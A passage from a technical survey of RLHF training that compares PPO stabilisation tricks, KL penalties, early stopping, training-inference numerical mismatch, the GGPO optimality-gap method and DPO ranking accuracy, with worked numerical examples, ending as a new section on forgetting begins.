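### Remedies from 2023

Zheng and colleagues tried many of the adjustments engineers had proposed for PPO. Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation made no difference. Subtracting the mean as well, and then clipping the result to between −δ and δ, kept training stable for a while. But with δ = 0.3, the KL divergence and other warning signs still rose slowly, which suggested that a longer run would also collapse. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect.

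Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability, and the entropy bonus was much more sensitive to its settings. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, responses improved while the policy's divergence from the original model stayed close to zero. Either π* was close to the original model or training may have stopped well short of π*, and the logs are not enough to tell which.

PPO also failed badly when it started from a policy without supervised fine-tuning. Initialising the value function from the reward model or the fine-tuned model gave similar results, but training it alone before PPO made the run more stable.

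Zheng and colleagues combined the most useful adjustments in a recipe called PPO-max, which kept training stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human judges preferred the responses of the model trained with PPO-max in 62% of comparisons and those of the fine-tuned model in 5%. The researchers caution that they aimed for stability rather than the best final performance, and that stability does not guarantee better results.

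Some of these adjustments also change the optimum. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, clipping them at 0.3 standard deviations gives about 76% of responses either the highest or the lowest possible value. A response slightly above average then earns as much as the best one, so the reward no longer makes π* favour the best one. Normalisation changes the strength of the penalty. Dividing rewards by a standard deviation of 2 makes a coefficient of 0.05 act like 0.1 on the original scale. If a stable run with such adjustments approaches an optimum, it is the optimum of a modified objective.

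### A weaker penalty that earned less reward

According to the formula for π*, lowering β always raises the optimal policy's expected reward unless all rewards are equal. In the three-response example, the expected reward rises from 0.731 at β = 1 to 0.881 at β = 0.5. Lin and colleagues found this pattern for coefficients between 0.3 and 0.05. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the highest possible reward and ended up worse than with 0.05. They observed this across more than 20 runs.

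They also report that LoRA, which trains small added modules instead of the whole network, may achieve a higher reward because full training collapses first. This is hard to explain by comparing optima, because full training can represent every policy that LoRA can, so its best value of J is at least as high. The difference must come from how far each method gets before it fails.

Because V's loss jumped around the time of each collapse, Lin and colleagues went back to the model from three iterations before the failure, reinitialised V, trained V alone for one iteration and then resumed PPO. Training still collapsed easily after 10 to 20 iterations, but it reached a much higher reward than before.

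The final settings were run with three random seeds, and the published scores come from only the best models. The evidence covers one small model and one software library, and the sharp limit at 0.05 probably depends on both. The evidence still shows that theory can predict the wrong direction for a change in β once training is unstable.

### When a better reward model replaces the tricks

Many developers have since dropped the value function, V. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO, which does not train V. Some of its runs still collapsed, and errors in V could not have been the cause.

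They tested three stabilising techniques. The first was a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The second averaged the loss within each response before averaging over the batch, which stops long responses from counting more than short ones. The third normalised the rewards within each group and squeezed them into the range from −1 to 1. The table shows the best checkpoint they found before collapse in each run. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult requests, and its style-controlled version adjusts for features such as length. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

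| Reward model | Techniques | Step | ArenaHard | Style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL penalty | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| 7B | KL penalty, averaging | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| 7B | KL penalty, averaging, shaping | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |
| 72B | KL penalty, averaging, shaping | 500 | 90.03 | 89.11 | 73.80 |
| 72B | None | 600 | 91.04 | 89.37 | 75.03 |

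With the 7B reward model, averaging and shaping extended the useful part of training from 350 to 950 steps. These three runs all used the KL penalty, so they provide no evidence about its effect. Adding reward shaping raised the ArenaHard score by about 2 points but lowered the style-controlled and mathematics scores, so some of the gain in the longer run was in style.

With the 72B reward model, the techniques did not help. The two halves of the table use different policy models, so they do not isolate the effect of the reward model's size. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same policy model with reward models from 7B to 72B. Responses kept getting longer with the 7B reward model, but their length was much more stable with the 72B one. They also found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often caused instability or collapse. Inaccurate rewards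 therefore seem to be a cause of these failures, even when the gradient estimates are sound.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also biases that score upward. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. A bias of that size is a large part of the differences between the runs with the 7B reward model.

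For the released models, Wang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero and trained for about 800 steps in the RLHF stage. Without a KL penalty, the exact maximiser always gives the highest-reward response. The objective has no optimum between the starting model and that extreme, so the learning rate and the number of steps had to determine how far this stage moved the policy.

### How many times to reuse a batch

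PPO makes several passes over each batch because generating responses takes a lot of compute. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* tests the limits of this reuse with 80 models from the Qwen2.5 family trained on mathematics problems. GRPO became unstable at about 8 passes over the same samples and had collapsed by 16 passes in most set-ups. Splitting a fresh batch into up to eight smaller updates did not cause a collapse by itself, but it could when combined with four passes.

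Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further, but it does not pull the probability back. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, and updates to other tokens have raised its probability ratio ρ to 1.4 through the shared parameters. The clipped objective is flat there. The method that the paper proposes, CFPO, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

ρÂ − |Â|(ρ − 1)²/(2ε).

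At ρ = 1.4 this has a slope of −1, so the next update pushes the ratio back towards 1.2. CFPO extended the range of stable training but also broke down at 16 passes for the models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The same paper tests RLHF on Llama 3 8B, comparing CFPO with the usual clip while keeping the reward model and other settings unchanged. The average score on six tests of general ability fell by 12% with the clip and by 4% with CFPO. Both runs had the same objective J, and therefore the same π*, so the difference must come from the training steps. But CFPO also increased the reward more slowly, so its scores may have fallen less because it was at an earlier stage when training ended. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence from the reference policy would help show whether this explains the difference.

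### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Even a single pass over fresh responses may not be on-policy, because developers usually generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same response even with identical parameters. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes these differences to how each program rounds numbers and the order in which it adds them.

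The order of addition matters because computers store numbers with limited precision. In bfloat16, a format common in language models, the next number after 256 that can be represented is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice, with rounding after each step, gives 256, but adding 1 and 1 first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A small rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, and the resulting probabilities may differ much more.

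The two programs' token probabilities differ little on average. However, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) finds that their probabilities for a single token can differ by as much as 1.0, which means one program gives the token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

*LongCat-Next* (2026) traces collapses to tokens whose probabilities differ sharply between the sampling program and the training program. Often only one or a few tokens in a response had a severe mismatch, with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and as low as 0.01 in the training program. The other tokens in the response differed by only about 0.001 on average. Batches with more severely mismatched tokens tended to coincide with surges in the gradient and in entropy, which means the policy's output became increasingly random.

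If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the training program gives it 0.01, sampling produces the token 40 times as often as the training program's policy would, and an uncorrected update gives it 40 times too much weight. Multiplying by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.025, corrects the weight for that token. However, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out, correcting each token separately ignores the mismatch in the text that came before it. If every token's log-probability differed by 0.001 in the same direction, the probabilities of a 10,000-token response would differ by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the differences were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical factor would be about 1.1.

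In the *LongCat-Next* experiments, some remedies delayed the entropy explosion by only a few steps, while a filter that detects mismatched tokens and keeps the noisy data out of training prevented it. The evidence linking mismatch to collapse is partly correlational, since a policy that is already breaking down may produce more unusual tokens, but the filter's success makes a causal role more likely.

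Wang and colleagues made only one update per batch to keep training on-policy. This prevents the policy from changing between sampling and training, but it cannot by itself remove a numerical mismatch between the programs used for each, so the training may still not be exactly on-policy.

### Early stopping as a second penalty

Stopping a run before it converges keeps the policy closer to where it began, much as the KL penalty does. In a simple case, the two are exactly equivalent. Suppose each response has its own logit and training uses the exact natural gradient, the rescaled gradient for which Nika and colleagues proved fast convergence. Each step with learning rate η multiplies a response's probability by exp(η(r − βℓ)), where ℓ is its log-ratio to the reference policy, and then normalises. Starting from π_ref, the policy after t steps is

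π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β_t), with β_t = β/(1 − (1 − ηβ)^t).

This is the KL-optimal policy for a stronger penalty, β_t. When β = 0, the formula becomes β_t = 1/(ηt), so training for twice as long has the same effect as halving the penalty. The table shows the values for η = 0.1.

| Chosen β | β_t after 100 steps | β_t after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 |
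| 0.05 | 0.127 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.100 |

With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the result depends almost entirely on when training stops. Zheng and colleagues note that Anthropic had used this value and found no significant effect from the penalty, as the formula would predict for a short enough run. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty determines the result after 1,000 steps but not after 100.

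This equivalence partly supports the first view. A theorem about KL-optimal policies would still apply to the stopped run, with β_t in place of β. The match is only approximate with the ordinary gradient, which moves likely responses faster than unlikely ones. In the three-response example, small steps of ordinary gradient ascent without a penalty bring A's probability to 0.731, its value at π* for β = 1. B and C are then at 0.154 and 0.115 instead of 0.161 and 0.108, and the optimality gap is less than 0.001. The mismatch can be much larger when good responses are rare, because the ordinary gradient hardly moves them at first.

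Averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF is a third way to limit how far the policy moves. If the policy is log-linear and training has reached π*, giving weight α to the trained parameters and 1 − α to the original ones yields the KL-optimal policy for a penalty of β/α. In this model, averaging, early stopping with the natural gradient and a stronger penalty produce the same set of policies.

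In language models, however, the choice of method matters as well as the overall strength of the regularisation. Lin and colleagues measured how much reading comprehension, translation and common-sense reasoning a model lost for a given gain in reward. When they fine-tuned a model on its highest-scoring sampled responses, weight averaging achieved a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping. With PPO, it achieved a better trade-off than KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

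In DPO too, the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not earn the highest reward. Lin and colleagues trained a model with DPO for up to three epochs and obtained the lowest validation loss after one epoch, but the model after half an epoch earned a slightly higher reward. They suspect this is because a low DPO loss and a good policy are equivalent only when the optimisation error is zero. The evidence is weak, since the difference was slight and came from one experiment.

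### Penalties compared with stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges to compare the KL penalty with early stopping. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised policies against them, and measured both rewards as the KL divergence from the initial policy grew. At a given divergence, adding a KL penalty increased the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

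At equal divergence, a higher proxy reward means a higher J. The penalty therefore brought the policy closer to the optimum of the stated objective without improving the policy by the standard the objective was meant to represent. In the forum discussion *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reader quotes a caption that describes the penalty's effect on the gold score as "equivalent to early stopping". The reader asks whether anyone had quantified this, since the curves are hard to compare by eye.

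The gold reward follows a curve of the form

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence,

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at a distance e times as large, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence. If the best place to stop is at a divergence of 10, the whole gain has disappeared by 74. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. So the choice of how far to move the policy can matter a great deal for both kinds of training.

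Newer evidence on this comparison is less direct. In the RLHF experiment with Llama 3 8B, removing the KL penalty hardly changed the clipped method's score on Arena-Hard (21.8 with the penalty, 22.1 without). The average on tests of general ability fell from 0.531 to 0.505, so the penalty may have protected some existing skills. But the experiment did not match the runs by KL divergence, as a test of early stopping would require. Gao and colleagues did test early stopping, but only in one synthetic setting.

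Their result is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty was critical to stability. A penalty may be useful even if it is no better than stopping at a particular divergence, because without it the run may collapse before reaching that divergence.

### Does better engineering solve the problem?

Defenders of the first view can reply that these collapses result from poor implementation and are no reason to change the theory. This reply is persuasive for sudden failures. Errors in the value function, excessive reuse of samples and mismatched software all distort the estimated gradient of J, but they do not affect whether π* is the right target. Fixing them brings real training closer to the process that theorists assume. PPO-max, the token filter and the 72B reward model suggest that engineers can often make training stable.

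However, new systems have brought new failures, such as the numerical mismatch that arises because developers use separate programs to generate responses quickly. This mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models. CFPO and the restart method delayed collapse but did not eliminate it. A better reward model is a different kind of remedy from a better optimiser because it changes the objective and therefore the optimum.

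A stable run also may not have converged. Developers can choose when to stop it, rather than being forced to stop by a collapse, but their choice still affects the model they release. The choice matters most when the KL coefficient is zero or very small. With a larger coefficient and enough steps, the policy could settle near π*, and the exact stopping time would matter little. Developers would have to measure the policy's distance from π* to know whether a particular run has reached that stage.

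## How close trained policies come to the optimum

Theorists can ignore the optimisation error if it is small compared with the errors that remain after perfect training. For DPO, Han and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on the optimality gap, so even the exact minimiser of the loss on n comparisons generally leaves a gap of order 1/n. An optimisation error far below that level would make little difference. Checking this for a real run requires estimating the gap. The identity J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*) doesn't give an estimate directly, because π* contains the sum Z, which nobody can compute for a language model.

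### The adjusted-reward test

There is a way around Z. Define the *adjusted reward* of a response as its reward after the penalty:

R(y) = r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The adjusted reward R is the same for every response at π*, so if two responses have different adjusted rewards, the policy is not optimal. Conversely, any policy that gives every response the same adjusted reward must be π*. If R equals a constant c for every response, then π(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − c)/β). These probabilities sum to one only when c = β log Z, which makes π equal to π*.

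The size of these differences gives the gap. From the definition of R,

π(y) exp(R(y)/β) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Summing over all responses turns the left side into an average over the policy's own responses, and the right side into Z. So β log E_π[exp(R/β)] is β log Z, the maximum of J. The plain average E_π[R] is J(π). Subtracting one from the other gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β log E_π[exp(R/β)] − E_π[R].

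For the three-response example with β = 1, this reproduces the gaps found earlier:

| Policy | R for A, B, C | β log E_π[exp(R/β)] | E_π[R] | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1, 0, 0 | 0.620 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Partly trained | 0.818, 0.223, 0.223 | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.040 |
| KL-optimal | 0.620, 0.620, 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0 |

The formula holds only if the policy gives every response a nonzero probability. For example, a policy that always answers A has only one adjusted reward, 0.307, so the formula returns a gap of zero, although the true gap is 0.313.

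PPO already uses the reward and the two log-probabilities needed to compute R for any sampled response. The result is the gap under the reward used, so it does not include the reward model's mistakes.

### What a finite sample misses

In practice the two averages come from a limited number of responses. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that the resulting estimate of the gap is too low on average. With one response it is always zero. As the number of responses grows, its expected value never falls and approaches the true gap.

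The bias is mild when good responses are common. For the untrained policy in the table, the average estimate is 0.060 with two responses and 0.106 with eight, compared with a true value of 0.120.

The underestimate is severe when the reward depends on rare responses, because the exponential gives them most of the weight. In the earlier case, the reference policy answers correctly with probability 0.001, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.1, so the untrained policy's gap is 0.313. About 124 out of 125 groups of eight responses contain no correct answer, so all their adjusted rewards are equal and the estimate is zero. A group with one correct answer gives an estimate of 0.667, more than twice the true gap. The average estimate is about 0.005 for groups of eight, and still only about 0.22 for groups of 1,000.

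The estimator therefore fails in the same situation that makes PPO stall, and equal adjusted rewards in a small sample are weak evidence of convergence.

If rewards are only 0 or 1, a better approach is to estimate s, the reference policy's probability of a correct answer, by sampling from that policy, and then compute Z = 1 − s + s·exp(1/β). Moderate errors in s matter little when β is small. With β = 0.01, doubling a small but non-negligible s changes the optimal value by only about 0.007.

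### Training directly on the gap

Zhang and Zhang's method, GGPO, uses the sample estimate as a training loss. For each prompt, the program draws m responses, computes their adjusted rewards R_1 to R_m, and minimises

β log[(1/m) Σ exp(R_i/β)] − (1/m) Σ R_i.

Each response in a group of m gets a weight q_i proportional to exp(R_i/β), where R_i is its adjusted reward and the weights sum to one. The gradient update raises the log-probability of responses whose weight exceeds 1/m and lowers it for those whose weight is below 1/m. When all the adjusted rewards in the group are equal, every weight is 1/m and the update is zero.

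If the responses come from the current policy, the loss with unlimited samples equals the optimality gap. If they come from an older policy π_beh, the gap is at most C times the loss, where C is the largest value of π/π_beh over all responses. This bound can become very weak for long responses, because small differences between the two policies' token probabilities multiply. But the method never multiplies an update by this ratio, which makes it attractive in practice when sampling lags behind training.

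Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, using β = 0.01 and groups of eight responses. They compared GGPO with GRPO and with AGRO, an earlier method that minimises the variance of the adjusted rewards and has the same optimum. After 8,000 updates, the average accuracy on 1,506 problems from five test sets was 46.6% for GGPO, 45.1% for AGRO and 42.6% for GRPO. Each figure is a mean over three training seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points. In a single-seed comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model, the methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences.

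GGPO also performed better with old data. When the sampling policy was updated every 128 training updates instead of every 8, GGPO still reached 46.4%, while AGRO fell to 40.9% and GRPO to 39.0%.

A low GGPO training loss would still not show that a run has a small gap. The program keeps only groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. When s is 0.001, that discards over 99% of groups, so the loss is computed on an unusual selection of the policy's responses. The program also rescales the loss so that GGPO can use GRPO's learning rate.

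The offline experiment gives another reason for caution. The model trained on a fixed pool of responses from the base model, using each once. GGPO's accuracy on the MATH-500 test set rose from 33.0% to 59.8% after 240 updates but fell back to 48.3% by update 400. By then the new policy had moved far from the one that generated the pool, so a loss measured on that pool was a poor measure of the new policy's own gap from the optimum.

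### When moving the target helps training

The main GGPO and AGRO runs replaced the reference policy π_ref with the current policy every 160 updates. The table shows results for other schedules, and most of those runs used a single seed.

| Method | Fixed reference | New reference every 160 updates | Every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6% | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| AGRO | 41.5% | 45.1% | 43.9% |
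| GGPO | 33.0% | 46.6% | 45.0% |

In theory, refreshing the reference policy changes the target. As with repeated rounds of IPO, T exact rounds are equivalent to one round with the penalty reduced to β/T, so 50 rounds lower the effective β from 0.01 to 0.0002.

But this change can hardly explain a gain of 13.6 points. With β = 0.01, the original target π* already multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^100, so it would almost always solve a problem that the base model solved once in a million attempts. Refreshing the reference leaves the optimum's accuracy practically unchanged, and the gain must therefore come from how training proceeds.

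The update rule suggests a mechanism, since among correct responses in a group, GGPO gives less weight to those whose probability has already grown relative to the reference. A small β does not weaken this effect. A correct response with a log-ratio 3 higher than another's gets a twentieth of the other's weight. Copying the policy into the reference resets all the log-ratios to zero.

### A lower bound from best-of-32 sampling

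The same scores give a rough lower bound on the gap. A policy that draws 32 responses from the base model and keeps a correct one if there is any would solve 62.7% of the test problems. It can't make any response more than 32 times as likely as the base model does, so its KL divergence from the base model is at most log 32, or 3.47. With β = 0.01, its objective J is at least 0.627 − 0.035 = 0.592, and the KL-optimal policy's J must be at least as high.

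A trained policy's J cannot exceed its accuracy, since the penalty is never negative. The gap to the optimum was therefore at least 0.26 for GGPO with a fixed reference and at least 0.17 for GRPO. The base model's J equals its accuracy, 0.192, so GRPO closed at most 59% of the base model's gap. The true share is probably much smaller, because π* would also solve many problems that the base model solves less than once in 32 attempts.

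This is a large error by the standards of the theory, but not all of it is optimisation error. The test problems were not in the training data, so the figure also includes failures to generalise and any limits of the network. The network's capacity cannot explain all of GGPO's low score with a fixed reference, because the same network reached 46.6% when the reference was refreshed. GRPO's KL penalty also used the k3 loss, which has a slightly different optimum, but that optimum would still be right at least 99% of the time on any problem the base model has some chance of solving. These results come from mathematics problems with checked answers. PPO and DPO runs on human preferences may end closer to their optimum or further from it.

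### Does the model rank the pairs correctly?

Preference data allow a different comparison. For any pair, the formula for π* gives

log[π*(y_w)/π*(y_l)] = log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between the two responses is log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the share of judges who prefer y_w. With several votes per pair, one can calculate which response the ideal policy would make more likely, without training anything. A policy's *ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as the judges, and one can compute it for both the ideal policy and a trained model.

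Even the optimal policy π* need not rank the chosen response first in every pair. If 73% of judges prefer the chosen response and β = 0.1, π* ranks it first unless the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response is more than 10 higher than for the chosen one. Length alone can produce such a difference. Adding 50 tokens, each with probability 0.5, lowers a response's log-probability by about 35.

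*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that trained models fell well short of the ideal ranking accuracy and that DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

The DPO gradient helps explain this. At the start of training, every pair has a margin of zero and the same weight, β/2, whether or not the reference model ranks it correctly. If the reference model puts the rejected response ahead by d in log-probability, the ranking flips only when the margin exceeds d, which requires the pair's loss to fall below log(1 + e^(−βd)). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 to below 0.598 if d = 2, but to below 0.127 if d = 20. A run can therefore reduce the loss on most pairs without changing the order of many of them.

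Yang and colleagues call the set of policies with a positive margin but the wrong order the "undesirable solution space", and argue that training can get stuck there because the gradient weakens. How much it weakens depends on d. With β = 0.1 and d = 10, the sigmoid factor falls only from 0.5 to 0.27 by the time the ranking flips, which would slow training but not stop it. With d = 50, it falls to 0.007.

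Ranking accuracy is also an imperfect measure of the optimality gap. Suppose a trained policy matches π* everywhere except on one pair, where it gives the chosen response a probability of one in a million and the rejected one nine in a million, and π* reverses the two probabilities. The ranking is wrong, but with β = 0.1 the gap is only about two millionths. Many dataset responses came from other models or people, so the trained policy may almost never produce them. Poor ranking accuracy is strong evidence that DPO has not reached its ideal solution on the training pairs, but weaker evidence that the policy's J is far below the maximum.

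### From a small loss to a close policy

A low training loss might guarantee closeness without any direct measurement. In their proof that a constrained alternative to DPO is equivalent to a constrained form of RLHF, Yang and colleagues replace the exact-optimizer assumption with a condition on the average error. Let δ_i be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one for pair i, and let δ°_i be its value under the policy that the network would reach with unlimited data and exact training. They require that

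(1/N) Σ (δ_i − δ°_i)² ≤ ε²,

where N is the number of pairs. This is weaker than requiring every pair to be close. With 60,000 pairs and ε = 1, a single pair could be off by 245 if the others were exact. They also derive a bound from the loss to this average error, with a constant that does not grow with N.

A second-order expansion of the logistic loss shows how such a bound works. An error of Δ in δ_i raises the loss on that pair by about β²κ_iΔ²/2, where κ_i = p_i(1 − p_i) and p_i is the win probability that the best policy predicts. If κ is the smallest of these values, then the mean-square error is at most about

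2 × (excess loss)/(β²κ).

Suppose β = 0.1, every predicted win probability is 73%, and the training loss is within 0.001 of its minimum. The mean-square error in the log of the ratio between the two probabilities in a pair is then at most about 1, so the ratio could typically be wrong by a factor of 2.7. If one pair had a win probability of 99%, the bound would rise to about 20, and the typical factor to about 90. A policy can therefore differ considerably from the optimum even when its loss is close to the minimum, especially when β is small.

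Yang and colleagues assume that no preference is too close to certain, which keeps κ away from zero. Unanimous labels violate this assumption if the network can fit them, since p_i then approaches 1. Yang and colleagues describe their guarantee as verifiable from training diagnostics, but the excess loss is measured from the lowest loss the network could reach, which developers don't know for a language model. When the loss curve flattens, training may be near this minimum or may only be progressing slowly.

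A small error on the training pairs also doesn't limit how far the policy can be from the optimum on other responses. For example, the earlier policy that mostly answers C has a mean-square error of zero on the pair A and B but an optimality gap of 1.900.

### Reward and divergence at the end of PPO

For PPO, plots of reward against KL divergence provide indirect evidence. Comparing PPO with KL-regularised Q-learning, Brown and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models with different penalty coefficients and recorded each model's final reward and divergence from the starting policy. Each run used 75,000 responses, or about 390 batches.

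If every run had reached its exact optimum, these points would lie on a smooth rising curve. Lowering β increases both the reward and the divergence of π*, and π* has the highest possible reward at its divergence. In the three-response example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 increases the reward and raises the divergence from 0.111 to 0.328. A run with more divergence and less reward than another cannot be optimal. If its divergence is higher by k and its reward lower by v, its optimality gap is at least v + βk.

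The measured curves of both methods were not monotone even after smoothing, which Brown and colleagues attribute mainly to training noise. An exact optimiser would return the same policy every time, so training noise departs from the exact-optimum assumption. But evidence on the size of this noise is limited, because some of the irregularity may come from the evaluation and Brown and colleagues could not do many repeated runs.

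The curves for the two methods were very similar, but this is weak evidence that both had reached the best available trade-off, because the methods are not fully independent. Brown and colleagues prove that their Q-learning updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of the clip. Both methods also started from the same models and trained for the same number of episodes.

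The language-model judge preferred the Q-learning answers at every penalty coefficient tested, which further suggests that at least one method missed the optimum. Because π* is unique, two policies that answer the same prompts differently cannot both be optimal for the same reward and penalty. The judge saw each pair in both orders, but the test used only 32 prompts per task, so the confidence intervals were wide and the difference may be small.

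Training some of these models for longer would be more informative. If J kept rising, the original runs had stopped too early. If J stayed flat, the models might still be short of the optimum, because in the rare-answer case J barely changes for hundreds of steps while still about 0.31 below its maximum.

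## Which policy training selects when several are optimal

Measuring the distance to the optimum assumes that there is only one. If several policies are optimal, the objective alone can't determine which one a run returns, and the result may depend on the update rule. This raises a further dispute about the exact-optimum assumption, over whether the optimizer affects only how fast a model learns or also what it learns.

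### When the optimum is not unique

With a positive KL penalty, J has a single maximiser, π*, over all probability distributions. This uniqueness commonly fails in three ways.

- **No penalty.** If β is zero, every policy that answers only with top-scoring responses is optimal.
- **Binary rewards.** Programs that check mathematics or code usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so many different responses tie for the highest reward.
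- **Partial data.** A preference dataset that never compares some responses leaves their probabilities open, as the DPO loss does.

Different weights can also produce the same policy. A network that multiplies two of its weights gives the same output whether they are 2 and 3 or 3 and 2. Evidence that two optimisers reach different weights therefore does not prove that the trained models behave differently.

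### Two correct answers and one wrong one

Suppose responses A and B both earn a reward of 1, C earns 0, and there is no KL penalty. The starting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Any policy that never answers C is optimal. The calculation that follows is an original illustration, not a result from the literature.

The natural policy gradient multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr) and normalises. A and B have the same reward, so they get the same factor and their ratio stays at 6:1. As C disappears, the policy approaches (0.857, 0.143, 0). Of all the optimal policies, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, 0.357. Always answering A has a divergence of 0.511, and always answering B has one of 2.303.

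Ordinary gradient ascent changes the logits θ instead. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to a response's logit is p(r − r̄), where p is its probability and r̄ is the average reward, here 1 − p_C. A's logit therefore rises at the rate p_A·p_C and B's at p_B·p_C. Subtracting gives

d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = (p_A − p_B)·p_C.

Whichever of A and B starts with the higher probability pulls further ahead for as long as C has any probability. The same rates imply that exp(−θ_A) and exp(−θ_B) fall equally fast, so exp(−θ_B) − exp(−θ_A) stays constant. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, this difference is 1/0.1 − 1/0.6 = 8.33. B's logit therefore stays below log(1/8.33), but A's logit has no such limit. Because the three logits have a constant sum, C's probability can reach zero only if A's logit grows without bound. With very small steps, training therefore ends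 with all the probability on A.

| Probability of C | A and B, natural gradient | A and B, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 (start) | 0.600, 0.100 | 0.600, 0.100 |
| 0.010 | 0.849, 0.141 | 0.961, 0.029 |
| 0.001 | 0.856, 0.143 | 0.989, 0.010 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.857, 0.143 | 1, 0 |

Both methods maximise the same reward from the same start, and both succeed. The choice of method affects which correct answer the model gives.

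Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, behaves like the natural gradient here. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. A's gradient starts out six times B's, but dividing by size gives both logits the same step, so the ratio stays at 6:1 and the same happens at the next step. This requires exact gradients and no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters). In a language model, sampling noise and shared parameters would make the steps unequal.

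The policy PPO reaches depends on the number of passes over each batch. With one small update per batch, PPO follows the ordinary gradient. If the passes continue until clipping with ε = 0.2 has stopped the updates for both A and B, the first iteration ends near (0.72, 0.12, 0.16), where the ratio of A to B is again 6:1.

A small KL penalty makes the optimum unique but doesn't necessarily change where a run stops. With β = 0.001, π* is almost exactly (0.857, 0.143, 0). But when ordinary gradient ascent has reduced the probability of C to 0.01, the drift towards A is still about 70 times as strong as the penalty's pull back towards the 6:1 ratio. A run that ends soon afterwards returns a policy that mostly answers A.

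### A theorem about the closest optimum

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that online reinforcement learning generally selects the optimal policy closest to the starting model. Its theorem covers binary rewards without a KL penalty, and the proof treats training as two repeated steps.

1. Take the current policy π, discard the wrong responses and rescale the rest to sum to one. Of all the policies that are always correct, the result, q, has the smallest KL(q‖π).
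2. Replace π by the policy that the network can represent with the smallest KL(q‖π), and repeat.

In the example, one round gives (0.857, 0.143, 0), which matches the natural gradient. The convergence result assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, such as the log-linear policies, and include an optimal one. It also assumes full support, meaning that every policy gives every response nonzero probability. An always-correct policy gives wrong responses zero probability, so in practice the optimum can only be a limit of full-support policies.

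The second step must be exact, or its errors must have a finite sum over the whole run. Ordinary policy gradient fails this condition in the example. It takes one small step towards q, which raises A's logit more than B's, and then computes a new q from the changed policy. Later steps would restore B's share if q stayed fixed, but q is recalculated each time, so the drift towards A becomes part of the next target.

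The error at each step is roughly the remaining probability of C. Under ordinary gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1, this probability falls like 1/(2t) after t steps, so the sum of the errors grows without limit. Under the natural gradient, it falls exponentially, so the sum is finite. The example is therefore compatible with the theorem's detailed conditions but contradicts the simpler claim that policy gradient always selects the closest optimum.

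Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, so training may not converge exactly to the closest policy. Because they offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency, its value depends on their experiments.

### Forgetting after reinforcement learning

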